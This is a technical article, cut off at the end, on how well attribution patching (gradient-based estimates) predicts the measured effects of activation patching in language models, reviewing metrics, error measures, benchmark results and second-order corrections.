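# How accurately first-order linear attributions predict the effects of real interventions

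## Interventions, and the gradient estimate that stands in for them

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much a neural network's output would change if someone altered one of its internal parts. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of the computations inside it. Researchers in this field usually test whether a part matters by changing its activation (the number or list of numbers it produces on a given input), running the rest of the network, and observing the output. This direct test is slow because a language model has many parts and each needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the effects for all the parts at once by assuming that the output changes in proportion to the change in each activation.

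Language models are not linear, so the gradient estimate is sometimes wrong, and sometimes badly wrong. These errors matter because much work now relies on the estimate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe attribution patching as a standard tool in automated searches for circuits, the subsets of a network that researchers believe produce a given behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

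Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long vector. Every layer reads that vector and adds to it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

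Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes query, key and value vectors from the residual stream at each position. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, applies a softmax to get attention weights that sum to one, and outputs the average of the values using those weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear activation function, and writes a fixed vector back in proportion to the result. Before a head or an MLP layer reads the stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size.

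Much of this computation is addition and multiplication by fixed weights, which a gradient captures exactly. Errors in the gradient estimate come from attention, activation functions, normalisation denominators and sometimes the way the experimenter scores the output.

A component is any internal part whose activation a researcher can change separately, such as an attention head's output, a neuron, or a query or key vector. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two components.

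### Activation patching

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of prompts. The first is "City: Barcelona" followed by "Country:" on a new line, and the second replaces Barcelona with Beijing. A capable model continues the first with Spain and the second with China.

Activation patching tests what one attention head contributes. A researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the head's activation, a on the Barcelona prompt and a′ on the Beijing prompt. She then runs the Barcelona prompt again, replaces the head's activation with a′, and lets the later layers compute from the new value. If the model now favors Spain less, the head carried information about which city the prompt named.

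The formula needs a metric M, a single number that the researcher reads from the output, such as the log-probability of Spain. With δ = a′ − a for the change in the activation, the measured effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Everything upstream of the head keeps its Barcelona value and everything downstream recomputes.

The choice of prompts affects which components show an effect. Both prompts here have the same layout and call for the same sort of answer, so a component that only registers "a country comes next" should have nearly the same activation on both, which makes δ close to zero and the effect negligible. Activations are identical at positions before the city name, since each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions. Changing the second prompt changes which components the intervention identifies. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim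 and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about the location of the Colosseum. Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre identifies the components that handle the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence identifies the ones that register the language.

The patching described above, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, is called noising. Denoising does the reverse, putting a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the right answer comes back. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show that the two are not symmetric. If the output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting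 one has no effect because the other compensates. Researchers have found backup heads in real models that compensate in this way when an earlier head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. In a strictly linear network, the two directions would give the same number with opposite signs, so a difference in size is evidence of nonlinearity.

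Ablation, which removes a component's contribution, fits the same formula with a different choice of δ. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, so δ = −a. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, ā, so δ = ā − a. Resample ablation takes the value from another prompt, so it is the same as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between prompts in most situations, because zero has no special meaning for most activations and ablations tend to move the inputs to later layers further from those seen in training.

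### What the measured effect depends on

Researchers call a gradient estimate accurate when it agrees with activation patching. But the results of patching depend on the experimenter's choices, and the choice of metric directly affects how accurate a gradient estimate can be.

Three common metrics are the probability of the correct token, its log-probability, and the logit difference, which here is the logit of Spain minus the logit of China. Probability depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide the effect of a patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found this problem in indirect object identification, a widely used test in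 which a model has to finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with Mary. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has a few heads that make the right answer less likely. In the corrupted run the right name had a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the probability metric missed one of these heads, which the logit difference detected.

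Log-probability flattens out as the model becomes confident in the correct token. Its slope with respect to the correct logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability of that token, so at p = 0.99 the slope is 0.01. If a patch lowers that logit by 10 and leaves the others unchanged, the log-probability falls by about 5.4, but the linear estimate from the starting slope is a fall of 0.1. This error would occur even if the network were perfectly linear up to the logits.

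The logit difference avoids the problem because it is linear in the logits. Kramár and colleagues note that this linearity might make gradient estimates look too accurate, and they report their main results on the negative log-probability. They also observe that the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks, and that choice may mean little when several continuations are plausible. Nanda describes another pitfall in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method. If the clean run scores +x and the corrupted run −x, a patch that wipes out the logits scores zero and so appears to recover half the behaviour.

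The method of corruption also affects the results. Some researchers make the second prompt by swapping in a related word, while others add random Gaussian noise to the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, and found that the peak effect among the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise disturbs the mechanism under study. On clean prompts for the John and Mary task, the heads that copy the answer to the output place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name on average, but under noise they split it almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. The choice of which tokens to corrupt also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of John, patching missed most of these copying heads, but when they instead corrupted the first mentions of both names, nearly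 every variant of the technique found all three.

A gradient estimate can agree closely with activation patching and still suffer from a poor choice of prompts. An error rate measured with one metric and corruption method may not hold for others.

### The gradient estimate

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass, meaning a full run of the model on a prompt, for every component. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, which has 2.7 billion neuron components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At one run per second, patching them all would take about 85 years for one pair of prompts, and researchers usually want an average over many pairs.

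The cheap alternative starts from the Taylor expansion of the metric around the unpatched activation:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, a vector that holds, for each number in the activation, the rate at which the metric changes when that number moves slightly. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching drops every term after the gradient:

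Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

Suppose a head's output is two numbers, with gradient (0.5, −0.2), and the patch changes them by (−2, 1). The estimate is 0.5 × (−2) + (−0.2) × 1 = −1.2. The real effect is −1.2 only if both slopes stay constant throughout the change.

The saving comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies the gradients for training. Backpropagation starts at the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer back towards the input, computing the gradient at every activation on the way. Attribution patching uses these gradients to estimate the effects of interventions. A forward pass on the Beijing prompt supplies every a′, a forward pass on the Barcelona prompt supplies every a, and one backward pass through the Barcelona run supplies every gradient. The estimate for each component then requires only a subtraction and a dot product.

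Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so the gradient estimate takes the equivalent of about four forward passes in total. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and subdivide only the layers that matter.

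The gradient has to come from the run that the patch would alter. Kramár and colleagues use noising, which patches corrupted activations into a clean run, so they take the gradient on the clean run. In his post, Nanda instead restores clean activations in a corrupted run and takes the gradient there. The gradient at the same component can be quite different in the two runs, so one pair of prompts can yield two different estimates of that component's importance.

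Because the estimates are linear, the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum over token positions. Measured effects don't have to add up this way. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring them one at a time. Using probability as the metric may explain some of the gap, but they also suggest that layers restored together can block corrupted information that gets past any single layer.

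### Features and attribution graphs

Neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation as a combination of features, which are directions that often have a readable meaning. Only a few features are active on any given input. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and uses features to approximate the layer's output. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use transcoders to draw attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt, and its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. In one example, the model completes an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG".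 The graph shows features for individual words feeding features that promote the matching initials, which then feed a feature for saying "DAG".

The edges of the graph are close relatives of attribution patching. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the rate at which the input to t changes with it. Zero ablation of s would mean δ = −aₛ, so the first-order estimate of its direct effect on t is the edge weight with the sign reversed. The difference lies in which gradient goes into w. Attribution patching lets the gradient run through attention and normalisation, while Ameisen and colleagues freeze both, meaning that they hold the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values on the original prompt and treat them as constants. With Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can produce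 such graphs for popular models with public weights.

### Scoring an estimate

A researcher who has both measured effects and estimates for the same components can compare them in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

Correlation is the most familiar measure of agreement between estimates and measured effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reports two versions. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely estimates and effects follow a straight line. It ignores scale, so if every estimate were half the true effect, it would still be 1. Spearman's coefficient compares only the ranks. Zhang and Wang use another rank measure, Kendall's, which is the share of component pairs that the estimate puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. When most components do very little, much of a rank measure's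 score over a whole model reflects the ordering of effects near zero. This is a reason to measure overlap at the top of the list, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) do in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They report what share of the ten largest measured effects also appear among the ten largest estimates.

Other measures capture the size of the errors. Mean absolute error is the average of |Δ − estimate| over all components. Relative error, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is the sum of those absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects. An average over all components can be low even when the estimates for a few important ones are far off. In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 illustration, four components account for 80% of the error. Zhang and Wang avoid this problem by averaging the error over only the five components with the largest measured effects,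 then dividing by the range of the measured effects. A score of 20% on their measure means that the average error on these five components is a fifth of that range, so an individual estimate can still be off by more than a fifth of its own true value.

An estimate can be wrong about a component in two ways. A false positive has a large estimate but a small measured effect, and a false negative has the reverse. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, in which researchers rank components by estimate and then actually patch the top ones. False negatives do more harm because they never make the shortlist and so are never patched, whereas a single patching run exposes a false positive.

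Kramár and colleagues built their main measure around this procedure. They count the forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest measured effects when a researcher tests components in order of estimated effect size. With perfect estimates, this takes K passes. If the third most important component is 5,000th on the list, finding the top three takes 5,000 passes. The measure is useful to anyone who intends to check the leading candidates, but it is of little use to someone who wants to use the estimates as effect sizes. Kramár and colleagues state that they present no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the measured ones.

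## How closely the estimates match measured effects

Gradient estimates look much more accurate in some published comparisons than in others, largely because the comparisons test different kinds of component and score the estimates differently. The typical error is a few per cent for small components such as single attention heads, but much larger for whole layers and for the few heads that matter most to a behaviour.

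### Small components and large ones

Nanda made the first comparison in his 2023 post. He ran GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, restored clean activations in a corrupted run, and plotted the measured change in the logit difference against the gradient estimate. The two agreed well for attention head outputs, for queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most whole layers. They agreed poorly for the full residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer. He tested only one small model on one task, and he gives scatter plots but no error figures.

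His explanation is that a linear approximation works best for small changes. A patch to the residual stream replaces everything that earlier layers have written at that position, whereas a patch to a head changes one term in a long sum. Because of the normalisation step, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the whole stream. Early layers write to a stream that contains little else, so their outputs make up a large share of it. The first MLP layer has an additional problem, because later layers in GPT-2 small seem to use its output as an extended version of the token embedding, the vector that stands for each token at the input. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so a point halfway between two of these vectors usually corresponds to no token, and there is little reason to expect the model to respond linearly between them.

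In June 2026, Zhang and Wang published error figures by type of component. The median relative error for attention heads was 4.1% in Pythia-410M, 5.1% in GPT-2 small, 5.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B. For the residual stream it was 42% in GPT-2 small and 45% in Pythia-410M, which agrees with Nanda's finding. It was also 46% for MLP layer outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas Nanda had seen good agreement for every MLP layer after the first. The two studies used different models and prompts, and it isn't clear which accounts for the difference.

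For MLP neurons, the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether an experimenter patches the number that goes into the activation function or the number that comes out. Kramár and colleagues point out that the measured effect is the same either way, since a new input leads to the matching new output. But Zhang and Wang found median errors of 33% to 35% for estimates made at the input and 4% to 6% for those made at the output. An estimate made at the input approximates the activation function by its slope at one point, while an estimate made at the output uses the function's actual new value.

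Later work also found exceptions to Nanda's good results for queries and keys. When Kramár and colleagues ranked the attention components of Pythia-12B on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, the estimate placed many queries and keys with large measured effects far down the list. Patching these components often changed the attention weights greatly. Recomputing those weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, removed many of the false negatives.

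### Weak correlation, good circuit recovery

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the gradient estimate to edges. An edge is the connection that carries one component's output to a later component. Patching an edge changes what that later component receives directly from the earlier one, but not what other components receive directly from it. Exact patching takes even longer for edges than for components because there are far more of them, but the estimate still takes little compute. Each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so all edges into that input have the same gradient, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every edge. The method, edge attribution patching, averages the absolute estimate for each edge over many prompt pairs and keeps the edges with the highest scores.

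Syed and colleagues checked the estimates by patching edges one at a time in a four-layer transformer with no MLP layers. The model's task was to complete the documentation of a Python function. The R² between the estimated and measured effects was 0.27, or a Pearson correlation of about 0.52. Activation functions can't explain the discrepancy, because the model has no MLP neurons.

The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues conclude that the estimates make edges look about twice as important as they are. The slope is weak evidence for that, because scatter alone pulls the slope of an ordinary least-squares fit below 1. If this was such a fit, swapping the axes would give a slope of 0.27 / 0.531, or about 0.51, and the same reasoning would imply that the estimates were about half the true effects.

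Syed and colleagues make a stronger case for overestimation with individual edges. They took the edge with the most extreme estimate and moved its activation from the clean value to the corrupted one in small steps. The logit difference rose at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the starting slope overestimated the rise. Two other outliers behaved the same way. These outliers were edges from the token and position embeddings, and the researchers suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. Nanda offered a similar explanation for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

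Even so, the estimates did well at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues tested them on three tasks with published circuits: the Python task, the John and Mary task, and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They compared the gradient estimate with ACDC (automated circuit discovery), which tests edges by activation patching and prunes those that make little difference. They varied each method's cut-off from keeping almost no edges to keeping almost all of them, and compared the share of the published circuit's edges that it kept with the share of other edges that it kept by mistake. The gradient estimate had the best overall score on two of the three tasks, and a version of ACDC had the best score on the other.

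A method can have a low correlation and still recover a circuit, because recovery depends only on which edges fall above the cut-off. Suppose four edges have measured effects of 1.0, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.02, and estimates of 0.5, 2.4, 0.1 and 0.01. The R² is 0.19, mainly because the estimate for the second edge is four times too large. But any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.5 keeps only the two edges with large effects. Something similar happened on the John and Mary task, where only six edges outside the published circuit had an average estimate above 0.25 in magnitude.

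The correlation compares the estimates with measured effects, whereas the recovery score compares them with circuits that people worked out by hand, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. A lower score for ACDC means that its circuit differs more from the published one, not that the gradient estimates are more accurate than the measurements they approximate. Exact patching still helped on the Python task, where running ACDC on the edges kept by the gradient estimate recovered the circuit better than the estimate alone.

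The choice of metric also complicates the comparison. ACDC's developers recommended the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It can't be negative and is zero for the unpatched model, so the unpatched model is at the minimum, where the gradient and therefore every first-order estimate is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference, for the gradient method. The version of ACDC that beat this method on one task used KL divergence.

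### Finding the largest effects

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues judged the estimates against measured effects rather than a hand-made circuit, which is an indirect standard. They asked how quickly the estimates lead a researcher to the largest effects. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they treated the query, key, value and output of each attention head as separate components at each token position. In the other, they patched MLP neurons after the activation function.

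Kramár and colleagues chose prompts of varying difficulty. Two pairs were closely matched, the Barcelona and Beijing prompts and a version of the John and Mary task in which the second prompt changes the name of the giver. They expected these to be easy cases, because the prompts in each pair differ in one detail and the patch should disturb only the relevant circuit. A third pair consisted of two unrelated fragments of ordinary text. They also used two distributions of prompts, one with 120 pairs built from six names and one that tested whether the model chooses "a" or "an".

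Their measure, the cost of verified recall, is the number of forward passes needed to find the K largest effects. On a plot of this number against K, a perfect ordering gives a diagonal line, and the height of a method's curve above that line shows how many extra passes its ordering mistakes require.

A single bad estimate can greatly increase the number of patches needed to find all of the top K. Suppose a method ranks 99 of the 100 most important neurons in its first 150 places and the other one in place 50,000. Finding all 100 takes 50,000 patches, but finding 90 takes at most 150. Kramár and colleagues therefore also plotted the number of patches needed to find 90% of the top K on the two closely matched pairs. From the two plots, they conclude that the false negatives left by their corrected method are a small minority of components. That method uses the fix for queries and keys as well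 as GradDrop, which recomputes the estimates with the gradient through one layer removed at a time. The conclusion doesn't extend to the plain estimate, which missed many queries and keys.

Finding the largest effects with the plain estimate still took less compute than with any alternative tested. One alternative patched components in arbitrary order. Others patched random subsets or fixed blocks of components together and worked out the individual effects from the totals, which assumes that effects are additive. The gradient methods were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated text fragments than on the matched prompts, which is tentative evidence that they don't depend on a carefully chosen pair. They also still worked well on the two distributions.

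Kramár and colleagues caution that they tested few kinds of prompt and that other prompt distributions may give different results. They also left out whole layers and residual streams, which are few enough to patch directly. Their favourable results therefore apply only to small components, for which Nanda had already seen the best agreement.

### How large the errors are on the components that matter

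Zhang and Wang measured the accuracy of the estimated sizes, which the compute needed for verified recall does not measure. They tested seven models from five families, from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B. Their metric was the log-probability of the correct token. On the John and Mary task, they made the second prompt by swapping names. On Greater-Than and factual completion, they replaced the token in the third position with a random one from the vocabulary.

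The table gives the main error measure for six of the models. This measure is the average error on the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model | John and Mary task | Greater-Than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 44.1 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | – | 41.6 |
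| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 7.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8 |

The lowest error, 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, is doubtful. The task requires each two-digit number to be a single token, but Zhang and Wang say in a footnote that Gemma's tokenizer splits these numbers. They leave most of the corrected methods blank in that row for this reason, yet they still report an error for the plain estimate. The next lowest error is 14.8%.

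The error depends more on the task than on the model. On the John and Mary task, it stays between 15% and 22% across models that differ in size by a factor of more than 60, while on factual completion it is never below 41%. The corruption method could explain part of this difference, since swapping two names disturbs a prompt less than inserting a random token. But Greater-Than and factual completion both use random tokens, and the error is much larger on factual completion in all three models tested on both. The error does not clearly fall as models get larger, and on factual completion it is higher in Gemma-2-9B than in Gemma-2-2B.

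Curvature may not explain all of the error on factual completion. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the old and the new activation. With enough points, the estimate must converge to the measured effect of patching a single head. Using ten points only reduced the error in Pythia-410M from 68.7% to 63.9%. Either the response changes too sharply for ten points to capture, or something else contributes to the reported error.

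These figures are much higher than the median errors of 4% to 7% for attention heads. The contrast is greatest for Pythia-410M on factual prompts, where the median head has an error of 4.1% and the top five have an average error of 68.7%. The two percentages have different denominators, but that can't account for such a large gap. Most heads do little on a given prompt, and the gradient predicts their small effects well, but its estimates tend to be poor for the heads that a researcher is looking for.

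Poor estimates for the top-ranked heads can change which heads a researcher shortlists. On the John and Mary task, the five heads with the largest estimates included, on average, 78% to 88% of the five with the largest measured effects, depending on the model. On factual completion, the overlap was 47% in Gemma-2-2B, 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 31% in Pythia-410M. At 31%, a researcher who patched only the top five candidates would have found, on average, fewer than two of the five heads with the largest measured effects.

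Zhang and Wang trace one such miss in GPT-2 small. Head 11 in layer 4 helps to detect that a name has appeared twice in the John and Mary prompt. Its measured effect, 0.765, is the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but its estimate, 0.174, ranks only 27th. The estimates were otherwise good on this task when averaged over 50 prompts. The 20 heads with the largest estimates included 19 of the 20 with the largest measured effects, and the top 26 included 25 of 26. Given its ranks, head 11 must be the one missing from both lists, and a list of 27 would have included it.

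Rank correlation over all the heads can hide these problems. Kendall's coefficient ranged from 0.35, for Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task, to 0.72, for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. If there are no ties, the estimate puts about 68% of head pairs in the right order in the first case and 86% in the second. Yet the overlap among the top five heads was 82% in the first case and only 47% in the second. The two measures disagree partly because most pairs consist of two heads with small effects, and partly because Zhang and Wang computed Kendall's coefficient after averaging each head's scores over all the prompts, whereas the overlap figures are averages of single-prompt results.

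Averaging over prompts doesn't always cancel the errors, either. Zhang and colleagues found in their October 2026 follow-up that a component's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next on the same task. If an estimate is too low on most prompts, its average will be too low too.

Zhang and Wang also varied the intervention and the metric. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error for heads was 7.4% with random tokens, 16.1% with activations from another prompt and 18.3% with zero ablation. The metric made less difference when they patched 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M before the activation function. The error was 33% for the raw logit, 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the log-probability, with overlapping confidence intervals. Kramár and colleagues had worried that the logit difference would make gradient estimates look more accurate than they are, but in this test the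 effect was slight.

In the same study, Zhang and Wang used a sparse autoencoder to split the residual stream of GPT-2 small into features at two layers, and compared estimated with measured effects for about 2,500 features at each layer. The Pearson correlations were 0.9999 and 0.9996, against about 0.52 for the edges in the Python model. Changing one feature alters the stream only slightly, so close agreement is plausible. But a few features with large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimate of each small effect is accurate relative to its size.

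### Accurate effects and faithful circuits

Researchers often want the estimates in order to assemble a circuit, which raises the question of whether more accurate scores produce better circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared edge scores from exact patching with scores from gradients. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones as the circuit. It then patches everything outside the circuit at once with activations from a contrasting prompt, and checks how much of the original behaviour survives. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

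f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model.

Faithfulness depends on how many edges the circuit keeps, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Their circuit–model distance is the area between the resulting curve and the line faithfulness = 1, so lower is better. They also trained a small model to implement a known circuit, and they report how well the scores separate that circuit's edges from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

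| Test | Random scores | Exact patching | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary task (distance, lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, John and Mary task (distance, lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice (distance, lower is better) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Model with a known circuit (separation, higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

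Exact patching scores slightly higher on GPT-2 small and much lower on the other three tests. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its scores noisier. It also measures the effect of removing each edge alone, whereas the faithfulness test removes many edges together. Noise alone doesn't seem to explain the result for the known circuit, because it should pull the separation score towards 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28, which means that it tended to rank the circuit's edges below the others. The comparison also leaves out the benchmark's larger models, where exact patching of every edge would have taken too much compute.

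The difference between removing edges alone and removing them together comes from interactions. If a researcher patches two components in the same run, the second-order expansion of their joint effect is

Δ₁₂ ≈ Δ₁ + Δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the effects of patching each one alone and H₁₂ holds the second derivatives that involve both. Exact patching measures Δ₁ and Δ₂ perfectly but gives no information about the last term. That term is large when one component can stand in for the other.

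A gradient estimate can sometimes do better here precisely because it is wrong about the single effects. Take two inputs, a and b, both equal to 1, and let the metric be a smooth version of the larger of the two:

M = (1/10) ln(e¹⁰ᵃ + e¹⁰ᵇ).

Setting either a or b to zero lowers M by only 0.07, because the other is still there. Exact patching therefore ranks both as unimportant, even though a circuit that omits both loses the behaviour. The gradient with respect to each input is 0.5, so the first-order estimate for removing either one is a drop of 0.5. This is about seven times too large for one removal, but the two estimates add up to 1, exactly the drop from removing both.

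Nanda noticed something similar with the backup heads of GPT-2 small, which compensate when an earlier head fails. Their nonlinear responses largely cancel over a full patch, so the measured effect is small, but the slope at the starting point is not. The heads therefore appear important in the gradient estimate, which he suggests is partly an advantage. This advantage is unreliable, because two redundant components can both have gradients close to zero if they feed into a saturated function.

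In 2026, Zhang and Wang used the benchmark's evaluator to compare the plain gradient estimate with a second-order correction for curvature on six combinations of model and task. They didn't repeat the exact patching. The corrected scores gave a smaller distance between circuit and model in four of the six cases. In the other two, both on Gemma-2-2B, the correction made the circuits worse, raising the distance from 0.045 to 0.051 on the John and Mary task and from 0.071 to 0.092 on multiple choice. On the John and Mary task, the correction had reduced the error on the top five heads from 16.5% to 9.1%.

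Their run also shows how much the benchmark scores can vary. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the John and Mary task, they report a distance of 0.041 for the plain gradient estimate, while Mueller and colleagues had reported 0.16. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods, including the lead of exact patching on GPT-2 small, therefore deserve little weight.

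## Large changes and the curvature of the downstream network

A gradient estimate is inaccurate when the slope of the metric changes between the unpatched and patched activations, and the slope can usually change more over a larger patch. Researchers have tried to correct this by adding a term for the curvature at the starting point or by sampling the gradient at several points between the two activations. Both methods can bring the estimate much closer to the measured effect of patching one component, but they lose much of their computational advantage over measuring the effects directly if each component needs its own calculation.

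### The error of a straight-line estimate

The problem is easier to see in one dimension. Let g(t) = M(a + tδ), where t runs from 0 (no patch) to 1 (the full patch). The measured effect is g(1) − g(0), and the first-order estimate is the slope of g at t = 0. The error is the difference between the two:

E = Δ − ∇M(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

The quantity δᵀHδ is the second derivative of g at t = 0, which is the rate at which the slope starts to change as the patch begins. It is positive if the curve bends upwards and negative if it bends downwards. The Hessian H covers everything between the component and the metric, so it includes the attention, activation functions and normalisation of all later layers. The remainder Φ(δ) holds the terms of third order and above. Zhang and Wang bound it by

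|Φ(δ)| ≤ L‖δ‖³ / 6,

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L limits how fast the Hessian itself can change along the patch. The bound assumes a smooth response, so it doesn't hold across the kink of a ReLU, an activation function that is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones.

First-order estimates work best for small changes because halving a patch halves the estimate but cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

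Zhang and Wang estimated L for individual attention heads by computing the curvature at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound would always hold with the true L, but three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest. The violations in GPT-2 small were concentrated in the first layer, where the median estimate of L was 0.065, compared with 0.0001 in the last layer. The estimates were probably higher in the first layer because the output of an early head passes through more nonlinear layers. Gemma-2-2B did not show this trend across layers.

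The curve that Syed and colleagues traced for their worst outlier on the Python task has a negative quadratic term. It rises and then levels off, so the tangent at the start lies above it and the first-order estimate is too high.

The opposite error occurs for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which the first-order estimate ranked too low on the John and Mary task. Adding the quadratic term raises the head's estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, against a measured effect of 0.765, and moves the head from 27th to 12th in the ranking. The quadratic term accounts for 0.230 of the original 0.591 error, and higher-order terms account for the remaining 0.361. The quadratic term is therefore the smaller part of the error for this head, which is Zhang and Wang's own example, although they call that term the dominant part.

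### Adding the second-order term

The function f(t) = 1 − e^(−3t) has roughly the shape that Syed and colleagues found, a steep rise that flattens out. Going from t = 0 to t = 1 raises it by 0.95. The slope at t = 0 is 3, so the first-order estimate is 3, more than three times the true change. The second derivative there is −9, so the second-order correction subtracts 4.5 and gives −1.5, which has the wrong sign and is further from the true change than the first-order estimate. Adding the third-order term brings the estimate back to 3.

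Each correction overshoots because it extrapolates from the start, where the curve bends most, even though the curve largely straightens over the distance covered. The same method works well on the gentler curve 1 − e^(−t). From t = 0 to t = 1, the true change is 0.63, the first-order estimate is 1, and the second-order estimate is 0.5.

One remedy is to take shorter steps. If a researcher divides the interval into five parts and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each, the second-order estimates for 1 − e^(−3t) add up to 0.88.

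Zhang and Wang apply this idea to language models. For the residual stream of GPT-2 small at one position, H has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, but the correction needs only the quadratic form δᵀHδ, which is a single number. They compute it with two backward passes, without building H. The first pass computes the gradient and keeps a record of the computation. The second differentiates the dot product of that gradient with δ, which gives the vector Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product. The correction is half the dot product of Hδ with δ.

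The multi-step version moves the activation through K equal steps, with aₖ = a + kδ/K, and adds up

∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ / (2K²)

for k = 0 to K − 1. The bound on the error falls to L‖δ‖³ / (6K²), so five steps make it 25 times smaller. Each step takes one forward and two backward passes, which makes ten backward passes for five steps.

The table uses the same error measure as before, based on the five heads with the largest measured effects. The last column is for integrated gradients with ten points, and a dash means Zhang and Wang did not run it.

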